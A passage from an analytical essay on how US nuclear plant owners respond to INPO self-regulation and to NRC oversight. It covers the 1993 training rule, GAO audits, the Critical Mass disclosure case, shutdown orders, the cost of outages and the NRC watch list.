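The brief contains one of the clearest official statements of the idea that the threat of federal action makes voluntary standards binding. The lawyers argued that the policy statement had already created requirements "in any practical sense". They wrote that the NRC supervised training closely and could follow up a deficiency with an enforceable order or a license condition, and that utilities would have to comply given the agency's relationship with the industry. The lawyers had an obvious reason to argue this, since the policy was more likely to survive if the justices thought it worked like a rule, but the NRC did have the powers they described.

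### The 1993 rule

The NRC's staff sent the commissioners a new draft rule in April 1991. In October the commissioners unanimously rejected it as too broad. They called the staff's approach "highly prescriptive" and feared it would disrupt training programs that were working well. They told the staff to require the systems approach to training, to cover the same jobs as INPO's accreditation program, and to draw on the industry's documents for guidance.

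The NRC could not easily base public guidance on private criteria, so INPO had to give up the confidentiality of its accreditation criteria. In November 1991 it supplied them for the agency's public document room, but reports on individual plants stayed confidential.

The commissioners approved the next draft unanimously and published it for comment in January 1992. Almost all of the 30 people and companies that responded were directly involved in the nuclear industry. Most considered the rule unnecessary but accepted that the court had left the NRC no choice. One wanted the NRC to try again to overturn the ruling, citing a new directive from the president against unnecessary regulation. The NRC replied that it had run out of reasonable ways to do so.

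The final rule, 10 CFR 50.120, appeared in the Federal Register on April 26, 1993. It requires every nuclear plant to have training programs for nine kinds of staff, including shift supervisors, chemistry technicians and electrical maintenance workers, and to base those programs on the systems approach to training. Licensed control room operators come under separate rules. The text in the NRC's *Training and qualification of nuclear power plant personnel* does not mention INPO.

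*Training and Qualification of Nuclear Power Plant Personnel* (1993), the explanation that the NRC published with the rule, sets out INPO's role. Several commenters had asked the agency to declare that keeping an accredited program amounted to complete compliance. The NRC agreed only to consider continued accreditation, together with effective implementation of the program, "an acceptable means of demonstrating compliance". Its inspectors could still find that a utility was not running an accredited program properly. A utility could also comply without accreditation, but the NRC would inspect its programs to check that they met the rule.

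The NRC expected the rule to bring no change to accredited programs and no extra cost for the utilities that had them, which by then was all of them. It renamed one of the rule's job categories to match a new title in INPO's program. The NRC also kept some influence over INPO. It nominates people from outside its own staff as full voting members of the accrediting board, and it reviews changes to INPO's criteria to decide whether accreditation should still satisfy the rule. Because the regulation does not name INPO, the NRC could probably stop accepting accreditation without rewriting the rule, so INPO has its own reason to keep the NRC satisfied.

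### When a plant loses its accreditation

The accrediting board can put a training program on probation or withdraw its accreditation. Neither action automatically means that the utility has broken federal law, because the board judges programs against a standard of excellence, while the NRC's rule sets a minimum.

| | Probation | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| First step | The senior resident inspector or regional staff read INPO's report at the plant and discuss it with the utility | The NRC asks the utility to report the circumstances |
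| If the NRC finds no safety or compliance problem | It may take no further action | It may take no further action |
| If it finds a serious problem | It may ask the utility to justify continued operation, re-examine operators, inspect training or call in managers | It inspects immediately, and may follow with a letter confirming the utility's commitments or with an order |

The procedure is milder than "loss of accreditation" suggests. When declining staff performance calls for a training inspection, the NRC normally waits until the program is off probation, unless the problem is urgent. It then checks whether the training meets federal rules, not whether the utility has done what INPO asked. The resident inspector's public report mentions any significant safety issues but leaves out the program's accreditation status, including any probation.

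A utility on probation knows that federal inspectors will read INPO's criticisms and decide whether to act on them. Although no rule gives INPO's accrediting board power over a reactor's operating license, losing accreditation deprives the utility of its usual evidence that its training complies with federal law, and can bring inspectors to the plant immediately.

### Where the rule stands in 2026

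The 1993 arrangement was still in place in July 2026. That month the NRC published draft guidance for its inspectors, *Training Review Criteria and Procedures*, which accepts accreditation as a way for the large light-water (water-cooled) reactors in the current American fleet to meet the training rule. The draft also keeps the NRC's 1990s inspection procedure for training and provides for coordination with INPO under the two organizations' memorandum of agreement. This suggests that the NRC still handles probation and withdrawal in broadly the same way, though it does not prove that every step in the older account still applies.

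INPO has no accreditation program for advanced reactors yet, and the NRC would have to approve one before it could be used to meet federal training requirements. The NRC's new licensing framework for these reactors has its own training rule, which the eCFR reproduces in *Training and qualification of commercial nuclear personnel*. It also requires the systems approach and does not name INPO.

On July 1, 2026, the NRC proposed to rewrite large parts of its reactor regulations, including the part that contains 50.120. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the commissioners to review a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

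### Did the deadline drive the industry, or did the industry dodge the rule?

A federal deadline may have forced the utilities to act. INPO had talked about accreditation since 1979, but its board did not accredit the first programs until seven months after Section 306 became law. The utilities then accepted a deadline for preparing the rest, and the NRC made its restraint depend on the results. But a new accreditation program would have grown in these years anyway. Utilities needed time to analyze jobs and write courses, and some of the programs INPO accredited in 1985 must have been in preparation for years.

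On the other reading, the industry used INPO to avoid binding rules. It opposed the staff's proposal in 1984, before most plants had any accredited programs, and later took the case to the Supreme Court when even the government would not. The rule's content can hardly have been the main objection, since the NRC finally required in 1993 the same method the staff had proposed in 1984. For those nine years, the utilities resisted being legally bound to use it.

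They said that a rule would make everyone settle for the minimum. Accreditation survived the 1993 rule and still exists, which counts against the strongest version of that warning. But this does not show that Wilkinson was wrong in 1984. By 1993 every plant had accredited programs, and the commissioners had written the rule to accommodate them. An earlier rule, when only Oconee and perhaps a few other plants had accredited programs, could have done more damage.

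The two readings are compatible, because a utility that improves its training so that the NRC will not write a rule is both avoiding regulation and responding to the threat of it. The remaining disagreement is over whether workers were trained less well without a binding rule. Lochbaum, who credits Public Citizen and the courts with prodding the NRC into action, considers nuclear workers' training considerably broader and better than it was before Three Mile Island. He also describes a plant whose owner stopped training workers for certain refueling tasks. Years later, untrained workers there failed to put the head back on the reactor vessel correctly. Some of the overall improvement came from separate federal requirements for operators, and nobody can say whether a binding rule in 1984 would have produced better training.

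Documents of this kind are good evidence of what people asked for, when they asked and what they received, but poor evidence of motive. Wilkinson was trying to persuade the commissioners, and the Justice Department was trying to save a policy. An executive who cared about training and one who just disliked inspectors would both have asked for a policy statement. Minutes of the utilities' board meetings, or training budgets from before and after January 1983, might help distinguish these motives. But they would not show what the industry would have done without Section 306, because the law applied to every plant in the country.

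In 1985 the threat of federal regulation was industry-wide. If accreditation failed, every utility would face a new rule, including those that had done the work accreditation required. Since 1993 the rule has existed, and the risk falls on the individual utility that loses its accreditation and has to satisfy federal inspectors some other way. A poor performer now has a more direct reason to listen to INPO about training. But the NRC's first response may be only to have a resident inspector read a report, and the utility can keep its reactor running throughout if its training still meets the federal minimum.

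## Audits and interviews: what the NRC does with INPO's findings

A bad INPO evaluation can lead to trouble with the NRC only if someone at the agency reads it and acts on it. In May 1990 two congressmen, Peter Kostmayer and Edward Markey, asked the General Accounting Office (GAO) to examine what the NRC did with INPO's work. They were concerned that the NRC was substituting INPO's evaluations for its own oversight.

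### The 1991 audit

From June 1990 to February 1991, GAO's auditors read the INPO documents in the NRC's files and interviewed NRC staff around Washington and INPO officials in Atlanta. They list no plant visits or interviews with utility managers, so their evidence covers how the two organizations dealt with each other but not what utilities feared.

They found that the NRC hardly used INPO's evaluations at all, and saw no sign that it was using them in place of its own inspections. NRC staff said they would use an INPO report in "rare instances", but could not name one. They also could not identify a case in which the agency had followed up a safety problem after a resident inspector read about it in an evaluation. They explained that INPO's findings were very general, and that the inspectors usually knew about any serious problem already.

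In April 1990 a House subcommittee complained that the NRC had licensed the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire for full power without first reviewing certain INPO reports on safety there. Citizens' groups had obtained INPO reports on Seabrook and found "a litany of problems never before documented", according to the letter that D'Amato forwarded to the NRC. The NRC first answered that its staff did not need to read everything INPO wrote, because utilities already had to report significant violations and safety deficiencies. It then decided that reading INPO's evaluations would be prudent, and in August it issued new instructions for handling them.

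From then on, a plant's senior resident inspector had to read each INPO evaluation report promptly and confirm this in a note to a supervisor. The inspector had to check whether INPO's view of the plant broadly matched the NRC's, and whether the utility had reported every significant safety issue that INPO had identified. The inspector reported any large difference in view to the supervisor. But inspectors could not take the report away, copy it for colleagues or use it as a basis for regulatory action. The NRC would not normally refer to INPO's findings or track whether the utility had dealt with them. If a report raised an issue that could substantially affect safety in the short term, the inspector could ask the utility how it had responded, but only with the agreement of the head of the NRC's regional office.

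These rules make the absence of follow-up cases hard to interpret. An inspector who read in an INPO report that a plant's maintenance was slipping could inspect the maintenance and cite any violation, and the file would probably not mention INPO. The auditors' search of the files would miss such a case, although the staff they interviewed might have remembered one. Timing adds to the difficulty, because until August 1990 inspectors had largely used their own judgment about which INPO reports to read, and the audit ended only six months later.

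INPO's findings rarely affected licensing either. The NRC's hearing boards generally considered only the issues that a plant's opponents had raised, and a utility had to disclose an INPO finding if it was relevant to one of those issues. NRC staff knew of no case in which a safety issue from an INPO report had been raised through such a disclosure.

### Work the NRC left to INPO

The auditors did find that the NRC held back some warnings because INPO had already issued its own. The agency sent utilities about 90 information notices a year, each warning of a problem that might affect several plants. Over two years, its staff dropped about 12 more for this reason. In February 1990, for example, they were drafting a notice about wrongly set relief valves at three plants when INPO sent out a report on the same type of valve. Utilities still got the warnings, but only NRC notices would have been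 public. The auditors recommended that the NRC issue its notices regardless of what INPO had sent. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a summary of the audit, lists that recommendation as implemented.

The NRC had made a deeper cut in 1982, when it reduced inspections by its Performance Appraisal Teams to about three to six a year, "in recognition that similar evaluations" were under way at INPO. It had previously increased them from three in fiscal year 1979 to five in 1980 and 10 in 1981. The teams, each made up of six to ten experienced inspectors, examined how well a plant's managers controlled operations, maintenance, testing and training. They also helped the NRC judge how effective INPO was. NRC staff who had been responsible for the teams told GAO that INPO's evaluations were effective and more comprehensive than their own.

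The NRC still carried out thousands of other inspections a year, but the appraisal teams did the work most like INPO's. With fewer of them, the agency had less independent knowledge of how well a plant was managed, and so less evidence to act on if a utility dismissed INPO's advice about management. The cut also gave utilities a reason to keep INPO's evaluations rigorous, since the NRC could send more teams if it lost confidence in those evaluations.

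The NRC abolished the teams in the mid-1980s for a different reason. One had inspected the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in the summer of 1984 and missed the potential for the equipment failures that later disabled the plant's feedwater system. The agency switched to inspections that examined hardware as well as management.

### The fight over secrecy

In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, part of Public Citizen, asked the NRC for copies of INPO's reports on significant events at nuclear plants. These reports analyze breakdowns and near misses so that other plants can learn from them. Like INPO's plant evaluations, they depend on plant workers speaking candidly. INPO gave them to the NRC on condition that it keep them confidential. The NRC refused the request, citing the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for confidential commercial information.

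A district judge sided with the NRC in 1986, reasoning that compelled reports would be less candid, accurate and timely. A year later an appeals panel disagreed and sent the case back, partly because the NRC had ample authority to make its licensees produce the reports, a power the NRC conceded it had. The NRC won again in the district court in 1990 and lost again on appeal in 1991, when the panel asked for testimony from working-level employees about whether confidentiality affected their willingness to talk to INPO.

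The full D.C. Circuit threw out that ruling, reheard the case, and decided for the NRC by seven votes to four in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992). The majority held that information a company voluntarily gives the government is confidential if the company would not customarily make it public. The judges in the majority thought it "a matter of common sense" that disclosure would discourage cooperation, so they did not need the employees' testimony. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who joined the Supreme Court the next year, argued in dissent that the reports, and the NRC's response to them, would help the public judge how well the agency did its job. The Supreme Court declined to take the case on March 22, 1993, as the Department of Justice reported.

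Critical Mass also alleged that the NRC had planned to require much more reporting from utilities until INPO offered to run a voluntary system and share the results. The judges did not decide whether this was true. They held that the law does not oblige an agency to use its powers in whatever way makes the most information public. The Department of Justice's *The Critical Mass Distinction Under Exemption 4* (1993) then advised federal agencies that a document still counts as voluntarily submitted if the agency could have demanded it but did not.

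If the allegation was true, the reporting system began with a bargain like the one over training. The ruling made such bargains more attractive to utilities, because reports they submit voluntarily are better protected from disclosure than reports the NRC requires.

Secrecy also limits the regulatory threat to individual utilities. NRC staff told GAO that they would release any INPO reports the agency held if the law required it, which may be one reason inspectors could not take evaluations away. The letter that D'Amato forwarded quotes an INPO memorandum warning that "public and/or political pressure" might push the NRC to follow up on evaluations with regulatory action. INPO apparently did not want its evaluations to trigger NRC action, even if it benefited from utilities' fear that they might.

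### What Rees and the executives credit

Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), drew on well over a hundred interviews to explain how safety at American nuclear plants changed after Three Mile Island. He calls the industry's earlier practices appalling and gives INPO much of the credit for the improvement. His term for the arrangement is "communitarian regulation", which means roughly that the utilities hold one another to shared standards as a community. The title refers to the interdependence that William Lee described to the NRC in 1980.

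Rees puts shared norms first but also considers the government's role. He devotes a chapter to the NRC before he turns to INPO, and he sets out communitarian regulation in two chapters called "Industrial Morality" and "Communal Pressure". His later article with Gunningham examines industrial morality, outside pressure and the role of the state in self-regulation.

*Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter by the national commission on the 2010 BP oil spill, describes how communal pressure works. Once a year, INPO's president meets privately with the utilities' chief executives and reveals the grade of every plant, from 1 (the best) to 5. An executive whose plant received a 4 must explain the grade at the meeting. At dinner that evening, INPO congratulates only the plants that received a 1. One chief executive said that this gets "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on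 the poor performer".

Executives who praised INPO to Claims Journal (2010) after the spill gave similar reasons. Jim von Suskil of NRG Energy said that chief executives are "really challenged by their peers". Another executive said, "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately."

The interviews are good evidence that executives feel real pressure, but weaker evidence of where it comes from. The executives were recommending INPO as a model for other industries, and had little reason to say that it worked because people feared the government. They also may not have known, since none of them had run an American plant without NRC oversight. Interviews with people who stayed in the industry also leave out those who ignored INPO and were later replaced.

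The commission also found that the utilities' own insurer, which ties its premiums to INPO's grades, would require a utility that left INPO to show how it would get equivalent oversight. No utility had ever left, but the commission expected the insurer's board to quickly discuss dropping any that did. Losing its insurance would be a serious penalty for that particular utility, even if the NRC did nothing.

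Ellis, the former INPO president, described self-regulation on one of his slides as "not perfect and not sufficient".

### Complaints of deference and interference

In the 1990s INPO accused the NRC of interfering too much, while critics accused it of leaving too much to the industry. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, made that charge in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996). The title comes from an NRC official who objected in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself".

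POGO's investigators spent two years studying the NRC's list of safety problems that might affect many reactors. The agency could call a problem "resolved" once it had chosen a solution, or decided that none was needed, even if no plant had changed anything. Of 62 high-priority problems since 1984, it had closed 33 without any new requirement. Another 76 high-priority improvements had yet to be made at 62 or more plants. The count doesn't show whether some of the 33 proved minor when studied. Because the list covers shared technical faults, it offers little evidence of what the NRC did when a single utility ignored INPO.

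Two other findings that POGO cites are more relevant to the firm-specific threat. In a 1993 report by the NRC's inspector general, inspectors said that managers discouraged them from finding violations, and that those who did find them missed out on rewards and promotions. A later GAO report found that utilities, not the NRC, had been first to identify all 16 of that year's significant events. The staff had been confident in 1991 that inspectors already knew about serious problems, but these findings suggest that inspectors may often have known because the utility had told them.

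The Energy Daily's *Industry slams NRC interference, Selin orders IG review* reports INPO's complaint that NRC officials, especially in the regional offices, were intruding on the work of managers at many plants. INPO accepted that the NRC could regulate utilities and put pressure on those that performed badly, but wanted each utility to work out for itself how to improve. The NRC's chairman, Ivan Selin, asked the inspector general to investigate. Similar complaints from the industry reached Congress, and by the middle of the decade members of Congress were demanding that the NRC use more objective criteria and give utilities more latitude (Energy Innovation Reform Project, 2026).

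Both charges could be true, because an agency can be slow to order expensive changes at every plant while its regional staff put heavy pressure on the managers of a few. INPO had an interest in exaggerating the interference, but its complaint still suggests that utilities felt federal pressure well short of an order or a fine. Enforcement records show little of that kind of pressure. It also makes INPO's own influence harder to establish, because if NRC staff were telling managers what to fix, some of the improvements that followed an INPO evaluation may have had nothing to do with INPO.

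### How a finding could still lead to federal action

No INPO finding automatically triggers an NRC response, so any fear of regulation that makes utilities heed a finding must come from what the NRC might learn. An inspector who reads an evaluation may look harder at the area it criticizes. If the finding involves something the utility must report, such as a serious safety deficiency, the utility can no longer plausibly claim ignorance, and the inspector will check that it has reported the problem. INPO may also go to the NRC directly, and the *Changing Business as Usual* chapter describes four formal meetings a year between the two bodies.

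In the earlier example of a utility thinking of dropping out, the NRC had a 10 percent chance of learning about a lapse, and the utility's expected loss from federal action was $12 million. If an INPO report raised that chance to 15 percent, the expected loss would rise to $18 million. But if the resident inspector already knew about the problem, the report would not raise the expected loss. The utility would have good reason to fix the problem because of the NRC, but INPO's report would give it no additional reason.

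INPO's advice would still be useful to such a utility as an early warning. A manager who expects the NRC to find a fault eventually will want to hear about it first from an organization that cannot issue fines. On this view, the NRC's power to act makes INPO's advice valuable even if the NRC never reads it. This explanation fits the audit better than the idea that INPO reports problems and the NRC punishes them, but it applies only to faults the NRC might act on.

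One confidential exchange in the NRC's files shows how INPO and the NRC dealt with a utility that resisted. In January 1988 Zack Pate, INPO's president, wrote to a director of Philadelphia Electric about its Peach Bottom plant, and the company gave the letter to the NRC. Pate recounted that INPO had warned the company's chief executive about declining performance in December 1984 and had put the plant in its lowest category a year later. In June 1986 the NRC issued its own assessment, in which it criticized, as INPO had, a "defensive attitude" among managers. The NRC's chairman met the chief executive privately that November, while the plant was still running.

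The NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant to shut down on March 31, 1987, more than a year after INPO had given it its lowest grade. The oil spill commission attributes the order to INPO's concerns, but Pate, who had reason to claim credit for INPO, attributes it to reports that operators had been sleeping on shift. The company told the NRC that it had drawn up its 1985 improvement plan because of both "NRC actions and INPO criticisms", but it needed the NRC's permission to restart the plant, so it could be expected to say this.

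The chief executive did not defer to INPO even after the shutdown. When INPO's team returned in October 1987 and presented another list of serious problems, he asked, in Pate's paraphrase, why they were telling him this when the company had just reorganized.

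## The enforcement record: shutdown orders and the operating license

A utility needs an operating license to run a reactor, though it can disagree with INPO and keep the reactor running. Walker and Wellock write that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required a utility to get a permit to build a plant and then a license to load fuel and start it.

### The NRC's powers

The table lists the NRC's main powers, roughly from mildest to most severe.

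| Power | What triggers it | How fast it works |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of violation | A breach of the law, the NRC's rules or the plant's license | The utility normally has about a month to reply |
| Civil penalty (fine) | A serious or repeated violation | Months or longer, because the utility can contest it |
| Demand for information under 10 CFR 50.54(f) | Doubt about whether a plant still meets the terms of its license | By the deadline in the NRC's letter |
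| Confirmatory action letter | A significant safety concern that the utility agrees to fix | As soon as the two sides agree |
| Order | A threat to public safety, obstruction of an inspection, or failure to respond to an earlier sanction | Immediately, if safety requires it |
| Suspension or revocation of the license | Serious breaches of the license or the law, or false statements in the application | Suspension can be immediate; revocation would probably be slow if the utility asked for a hearing |

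Most NRC enforcement ends with a notice of violation. In 1987 GAO reviewed the agency's enforcement for Senator D'Amato and counted 12,170 violations in fiscal years 1981 through 1986. The NRC rated fewer than 500 of them as more significant. Over the same six years it issued 16 enforcement orders, only some of which required a utility to stop operating.

The maximum fine rose in fiscal year 1980 from $5,000 to $100,000 per violation per day. It is now $372,240, according to the NRC's *Adjustment of Civil Penalties for Inflation for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). The agency did not raise it in 2026 because a government shutdown had left federal statisticians without the price data needed to calculate the adjustment. In the 1980s the NRC generally did not fine a utility for a minor violation, or for one the utility had found and reported itself. Fines can also come late. More than a year after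 the Peach Bottom shutdown, Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, asked the commissioners to approve penalties against the company and the operators who had been on shift.

A utility must answer a demand for information under oath, and the NRC can use the answer to decide whether to change, suspend or revoke the license, though the demand itself is not a punishment. In October 1996, after inspectors found problems at the Millstone and Haddam Neck plants in Connecticut, the NRC required plant owners across the country to explain how they kept their reactors within legal limits, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Containment Design Flaw at DC Cook Nuclear Plant*.

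Confirmatory action letters record what a utility has agreed to do. The NRC wrote 150 to 200 of them between January 1981 and April 1987. A letter does not bind the utility as an order would, but a utility that fails to do what it agreed to gives the NRC a reason to issue an order.

Most NRC orders do not shut plants down. Over the same period the agency issued another 500 to 600, nearly all requiring changes in plant design. Some orders only make a settlement binding. In 2016, for example, the NRC and the Palisades plant in Michigan went through mediation over a leaking water tank, and the agency put the plant's promises into a confirmatory order, which it lists in *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Reactor Licensees*.

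When the NRC wants a plant to stop running, it first talks to the utility's managers. If they refuse, it can issue a "show cause" order, which requires the utility to explain why the plant should not close. The head of the NRC's operating reactor programs branch told GAO that utilities had shut plants at this stage without waiting for a final order. The NRC moved much faster at Peach Bottom in 1987. Within a week of hearing about the sleeping operators, it gave the utility 36 hours to shut down the one reactor still running, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987).

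### How often the NRC has closed running reactors

GAO counted five operating plants that federal regulators had ordered to shut down in the 25 years to August 1987. Four of the orders came in March 1979, two weeks before the accident at Three Mile Island, after engineers at the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania found an error in the software used to design pipe supports. The error meant that pipes might have failed in a strong earthquake. Devanney's blog post *without regard to economic and social* puts the number of plants ordered to shut down that month at five. The last order in GAO's count was for Peach Bottom.

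The total is much higher if it includes orders to stop for an inspection. Shortly before the NRC replaced it, the Atomic Energy Commission ordered 21 of the country's 50 nuclear plants to shut temporarily because of cracked cooling pipes, according to a newspaper report, *21 Nuke Plants Closed*. In January 1975, a worker at the Dresden plant in Illinois noticed another crack. The NRC gave the owners of every boiling water reactor 20 days to inspect their pipes, which meant stopping 23 reactors, by the count in Devanney's *a 50 million dollar hairline crack*.

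In July 1983 the NRC gave the operators of five more reactors 30 days to shut down and look for cracks. An anonymous source quoted in The Press' *N-reactors must close* (1983) said the operators had refused repeated requests to close voluntarily. One of the five was at the Brunswick plant in North Carolina. Headlines on the State Library of North Carolina's *N&O Index Card*, a newspaper index, show that the NRC backed off the Brunswick order within about a day and was considering a new one in August.

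Regulators have ordered either five plants or more than 50 reactors to shut down, depending on what counts as a shutdown order. Nearly all of these cases involved a technical fault that several plants shared. Peach Bottom appears to be the only running plant that the NRC has ordered to shut down because of how people were operating it. Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group, incorrectly describes the Peach Bottom order as the only shutdown order ever issued.

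INPO's evaluators mostly judge how people run a plant. At Peach Bottom, pressure from both INPO and the NRC over poor management was not enough until the NRC had evidence that operators were sleeping.

The NRC appears never to have revoked a power reactor's license for poor performance. Some owners have chosen to close troubled reactors permanently, as Haddam Neck's did to avoid paying for needed safety repairs. In such cases, the NRC's requirements can lead to a plant's closure without any action against its license.

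### Long outages that began without an order

Shutdown orders account for few of the longest outages. Lochbaum (2006), in *Walking a Nuclear Tightrope*, counted 51 outages of a year or more at 41 American reactors between 1966 and 2005. Four followed serious damage, such as a fire, and in 11 the owner had to repair or replace a large component. In the other 36, the owner had to fix safety problems that had built up over time. Fort Calhoun in Nebraska had a similar outage from 2011 to 2013.

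Of those 36 outages, only the two at Peach Bottom's reactors are known to have begun with a shutdown order, but the other 34 were not all voluntary. The 1985 outages at Davis-Besse and at Rancho Seco in California began with equipment failures. Others began with routine refueling, after which the NRC would not let the reactor restart. Lochbaum sorts the outages by cause rather than by who made the decision, so the exact number that utilities chose under federal pressure is unknown, though it is below 34.

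The clearest example of an owner shutting down a plant without an order is Sequoyah in Tennessee. In 1985 the NRC told the plant's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), that Sequoyah would be among the first plants audited under a new rule on whether safety equipment could survive accident conditions. TVA hired a company to check the plant first, and the results were so bad that TVA shut both reactors in August.

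Getting permission to restart the two reactors was much harder. TVA wanted to deal only with the equipment covered by the new rule, but the NRC also made it address the management failures behind the problems. When TVA refused to have outsiders check its repairs, the NRC sent its own inspectors, who found more than 60 problems in a single system. Neither reactor ran again until 1988.

The NRC can impose a long shutdown without ordering one, by refusing to let a stopped reactor restart. This is easier than closing a running plant, since the utility has already found replacement power and the NRC doesn't have to prove that the plant is dangerous enough to close. But a utility feels this pressure mainly after something has gone wrong.

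### What a shutdown costs

Suppose that a 1,000-megawatt reactor would otherwise run 90 percent of the time and sell its power at $40 per megawatt-hour. Its annual revenue would be

1,000 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.9 × $40 ≈ $315 million,

or roughly $860,000 a day. Even routine refueling is expensive at that rate. Refueling outages averaged 34 days in the first seven months of 2024, according to the EIA, the government's energy statistics office, and 34 days would cost this reactor about $29 million in sales.

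Fines are small by comparison. In 1996 the NRC fined the Salem plant in New Jersey $100,000 for failing to control access to the plant properly, which is less than three hours of the example reactor's revenue. The $1.25 million fine over Peach Bottom, then the largest in the NRC's history, equals about a day and a half of revenue, or a little over four days if tripled as a rough allowance for inflation. The $5.45 million fine that the NRC proposed in 2005 against the owner of Davis-Besse equals about six days' revenue.

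The law allows much larger fines. Three violations at the current maximum would cost over $1.1 million a day, more than the reactor earns. The NRC has not fined utilities nearly that much, so a manager judging by experience would worry far more about lost output.

Lost revenue is only a rough measure of what the owner loses. A stopped reactor uses no fuel, which saves the owner about $47 million a year if fuel costs $6 per megawatt-hour. But the owner still pays most of its staff, and may have to pay for repairs and replacement power. If state regulators let it pass these costs on to customers, its shareholders lose less. The Peach Bottom shutdown cost the company about $250 million, including its share of the fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The whole fine was half a percent of that amount.

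Lochbaum estimated the revenue lost in all 51 long outages, which totaled about 135 reactor-years, at nearly $82 billion in 2005 dollars. That is about $600 million per reactor-year, nearly twice the figure in the example. He used the average price of electricity, which was probably the retail price customers paid rather than the wholesale price a plant could earn.

At $315 million a year, a two-year shutdown would cost $630 million in revenue, close to the $600 million loss assumed in the earlier example of a utility considering leaving self-regulation. A 1 percent chance of such a shutdown has an expected cost of $6.3 million, more than the Davis-Besse fine. A manager could therefore think a long shutdown very unlikely and still fear it more than any fine the NRC is known to impose.

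### Is the license a believable threat?

Ayres and Braithwaite's warning that officials hesitate to use drastic sanctions fits much of the NRC's history. At a House hearing in May 1986, members of Congress asked the five commissioners what would make a plant too dangerous to keep running. James Asselstine said the NRC should have closed Davis-Besse before its equipment failed in June 1985. Lando Zech said he knew of no incident at any plant that year that had posed an undue risk, and Thomas Roberts did not answer. GAO recommended that the NRC write guidelines on when it would close a plant, so that utilities would get a clear signal. A senior NRC official replied that plants differed too much for "cookbook" guidelines.

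The NRC was also inconsistent. In June 1985 an inspector saw a worker asleep in Peach Bottom's control room, and that time the agency let the plant keep running. In 2001 its staff drafted a shutdown order for Davis-Besse, but the agency never issued it.

Money and the demand for electricity could weaken even a formal order. In August 1982 the NRC barred the first reactor at San Onofre in California from restarting until its owner had strengthened it against earthquakes. Two years later, when state regulators were about to stop the owner from charging customers for the idle reactor, the NRC let it restart with the work still incomplete. Lochbaum calls that decision deplorable. He also accuses the agency of letting the Indian Point 3 reactor in New York run until FitzPatrick, another reactor with the same owner, was back in service, even though Indian Point 3 had the problems that were keeping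 FitzPatrick shut. He infers that the NRC did not want to lose the output of both. Lochbaum is a longtime critic of the agency, but the dates he gives are consistent with his inference.

Those who consider the threat credible can reply that the NRC seldom needs to issue an order because utilities give in first. TVA did so at Sequoyah, and the branch chief who spoke to GAO described utilities closing plants after a show cause order. Utilities that believed the NRC would never act would have had little reason to give up hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. The operators who refused to close in July 1983 are evidence against this, at least for requests that concerned an inspection rather than years of poor management.

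The number of shutdown orders cannot settle the disagreement. A regulator might issue none because owners expect it to close unsafe plants and so close them first, or because it would never close a plant and owners keep unsafe ones running until something breaks. A rise in orders would be just as ambiguous, because it could mean that the regulator had become bolder or that utilities had stopped giving in.

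The two industries differ in how long unsafe plants keep running after the regulator learns of their problems, and by this measure the NRC's threat looks weak. In the 1990s, the NRC kept the two Salem reactors shut until their owner had fixed 43 technical problems. According to GAO findings that Lochbaum cites, the NRC had known about 38 of them before the outage, and about two of them for nearly seven years. At Davis-Besse, the NRC recommended another backup pump in 1979. The utility agreed to install it only in 1984, and had not done so when the existing pumps failed in 1985. GAO looked at five troubled plants, including Davis-Besse, and found that each had operated for years with serious safety problems that the NRC knew about.

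These histories cover only plants that got into trouble, so they leave out any utility that fixed its problems early because it feared the NRC. They do show that the threat failed at some of the worst performers, where a threat against an individual firm should matter most. INPO had also reported many "longstanding" management problems at one of GAO's five plants, Pilgrim in Massachusetts. The NRC had fined the plant's owner and repeatedly criticized its managers. The plant would improve in some areas and then slip back, and it kept running until the utility shut it down in April 1986 for more than three years.

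## A case of public pressure: the NRC watch list and Millstone

The NRC could also put pressure on a utility without fining it or issuing an order. From 1986, its senior managers met twice a year to identify the plants that most concerned them, and the agency named those plants publicly. INPO also graded plants, but it kept the grades within the industry.

### How a plant got on the list

The NRC created the senior management meeting to catch declining plants early. According to GAO, the agency's executive director for operations admitted in an August 1986 memorandum that the NRC had not always recognized signs of decline promptly.

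Before each meeting, the heads of the regional offices and of reactor regulation went through the data on every reactor and chose which ones to discuss. Staff compiled a notebook of inspection results, enforcement records and performance indicators, which counted events such as automatic shutdowns and failures of safety systems. If the managers discussed a plant but left it off the list, the NRC told the owner that it had been discussed. A plant in steeper decline got a "trending letter", which warned the owner that performance was slipping. The most serious step was putting a plant on the watch list, which could bring more inspections as well as publicity.

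Callan (1998) explains two of the list's categories in *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3*. A Category 2 plant had weaknesses that called for extra NRC attention until it had performed better for a period. A Category 3 plant had to stay shut until its owner put adequate programs in place and the NRC's commissioners then authorized a restart. Plants came off the list when the managers judged that they had improved. The Indian Point 3 reactor in New York, for example, joined the list in June 1993 and left it in 1997 (*NRC Watch List Sits at 13*, Public Utilities Fortnightly, 1997).

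INPO disliked part of this system from the start. In November 1986 it wrote to the NRC's chairman, urging the commissioners "not to adopt a separate set of performance indicators" for formal regulatory use. It wanted the NRC to rely on the industry's own data. The NRC adopted its own indicators anyway, but dropped one that measured overdue maintenance after the industry objected. A former senior resident inspector at the Millstone plant in Connecticut later told GAO that growing maintenance backlogs were among the signs of decline he had seen there.

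### GAO's 1997 review

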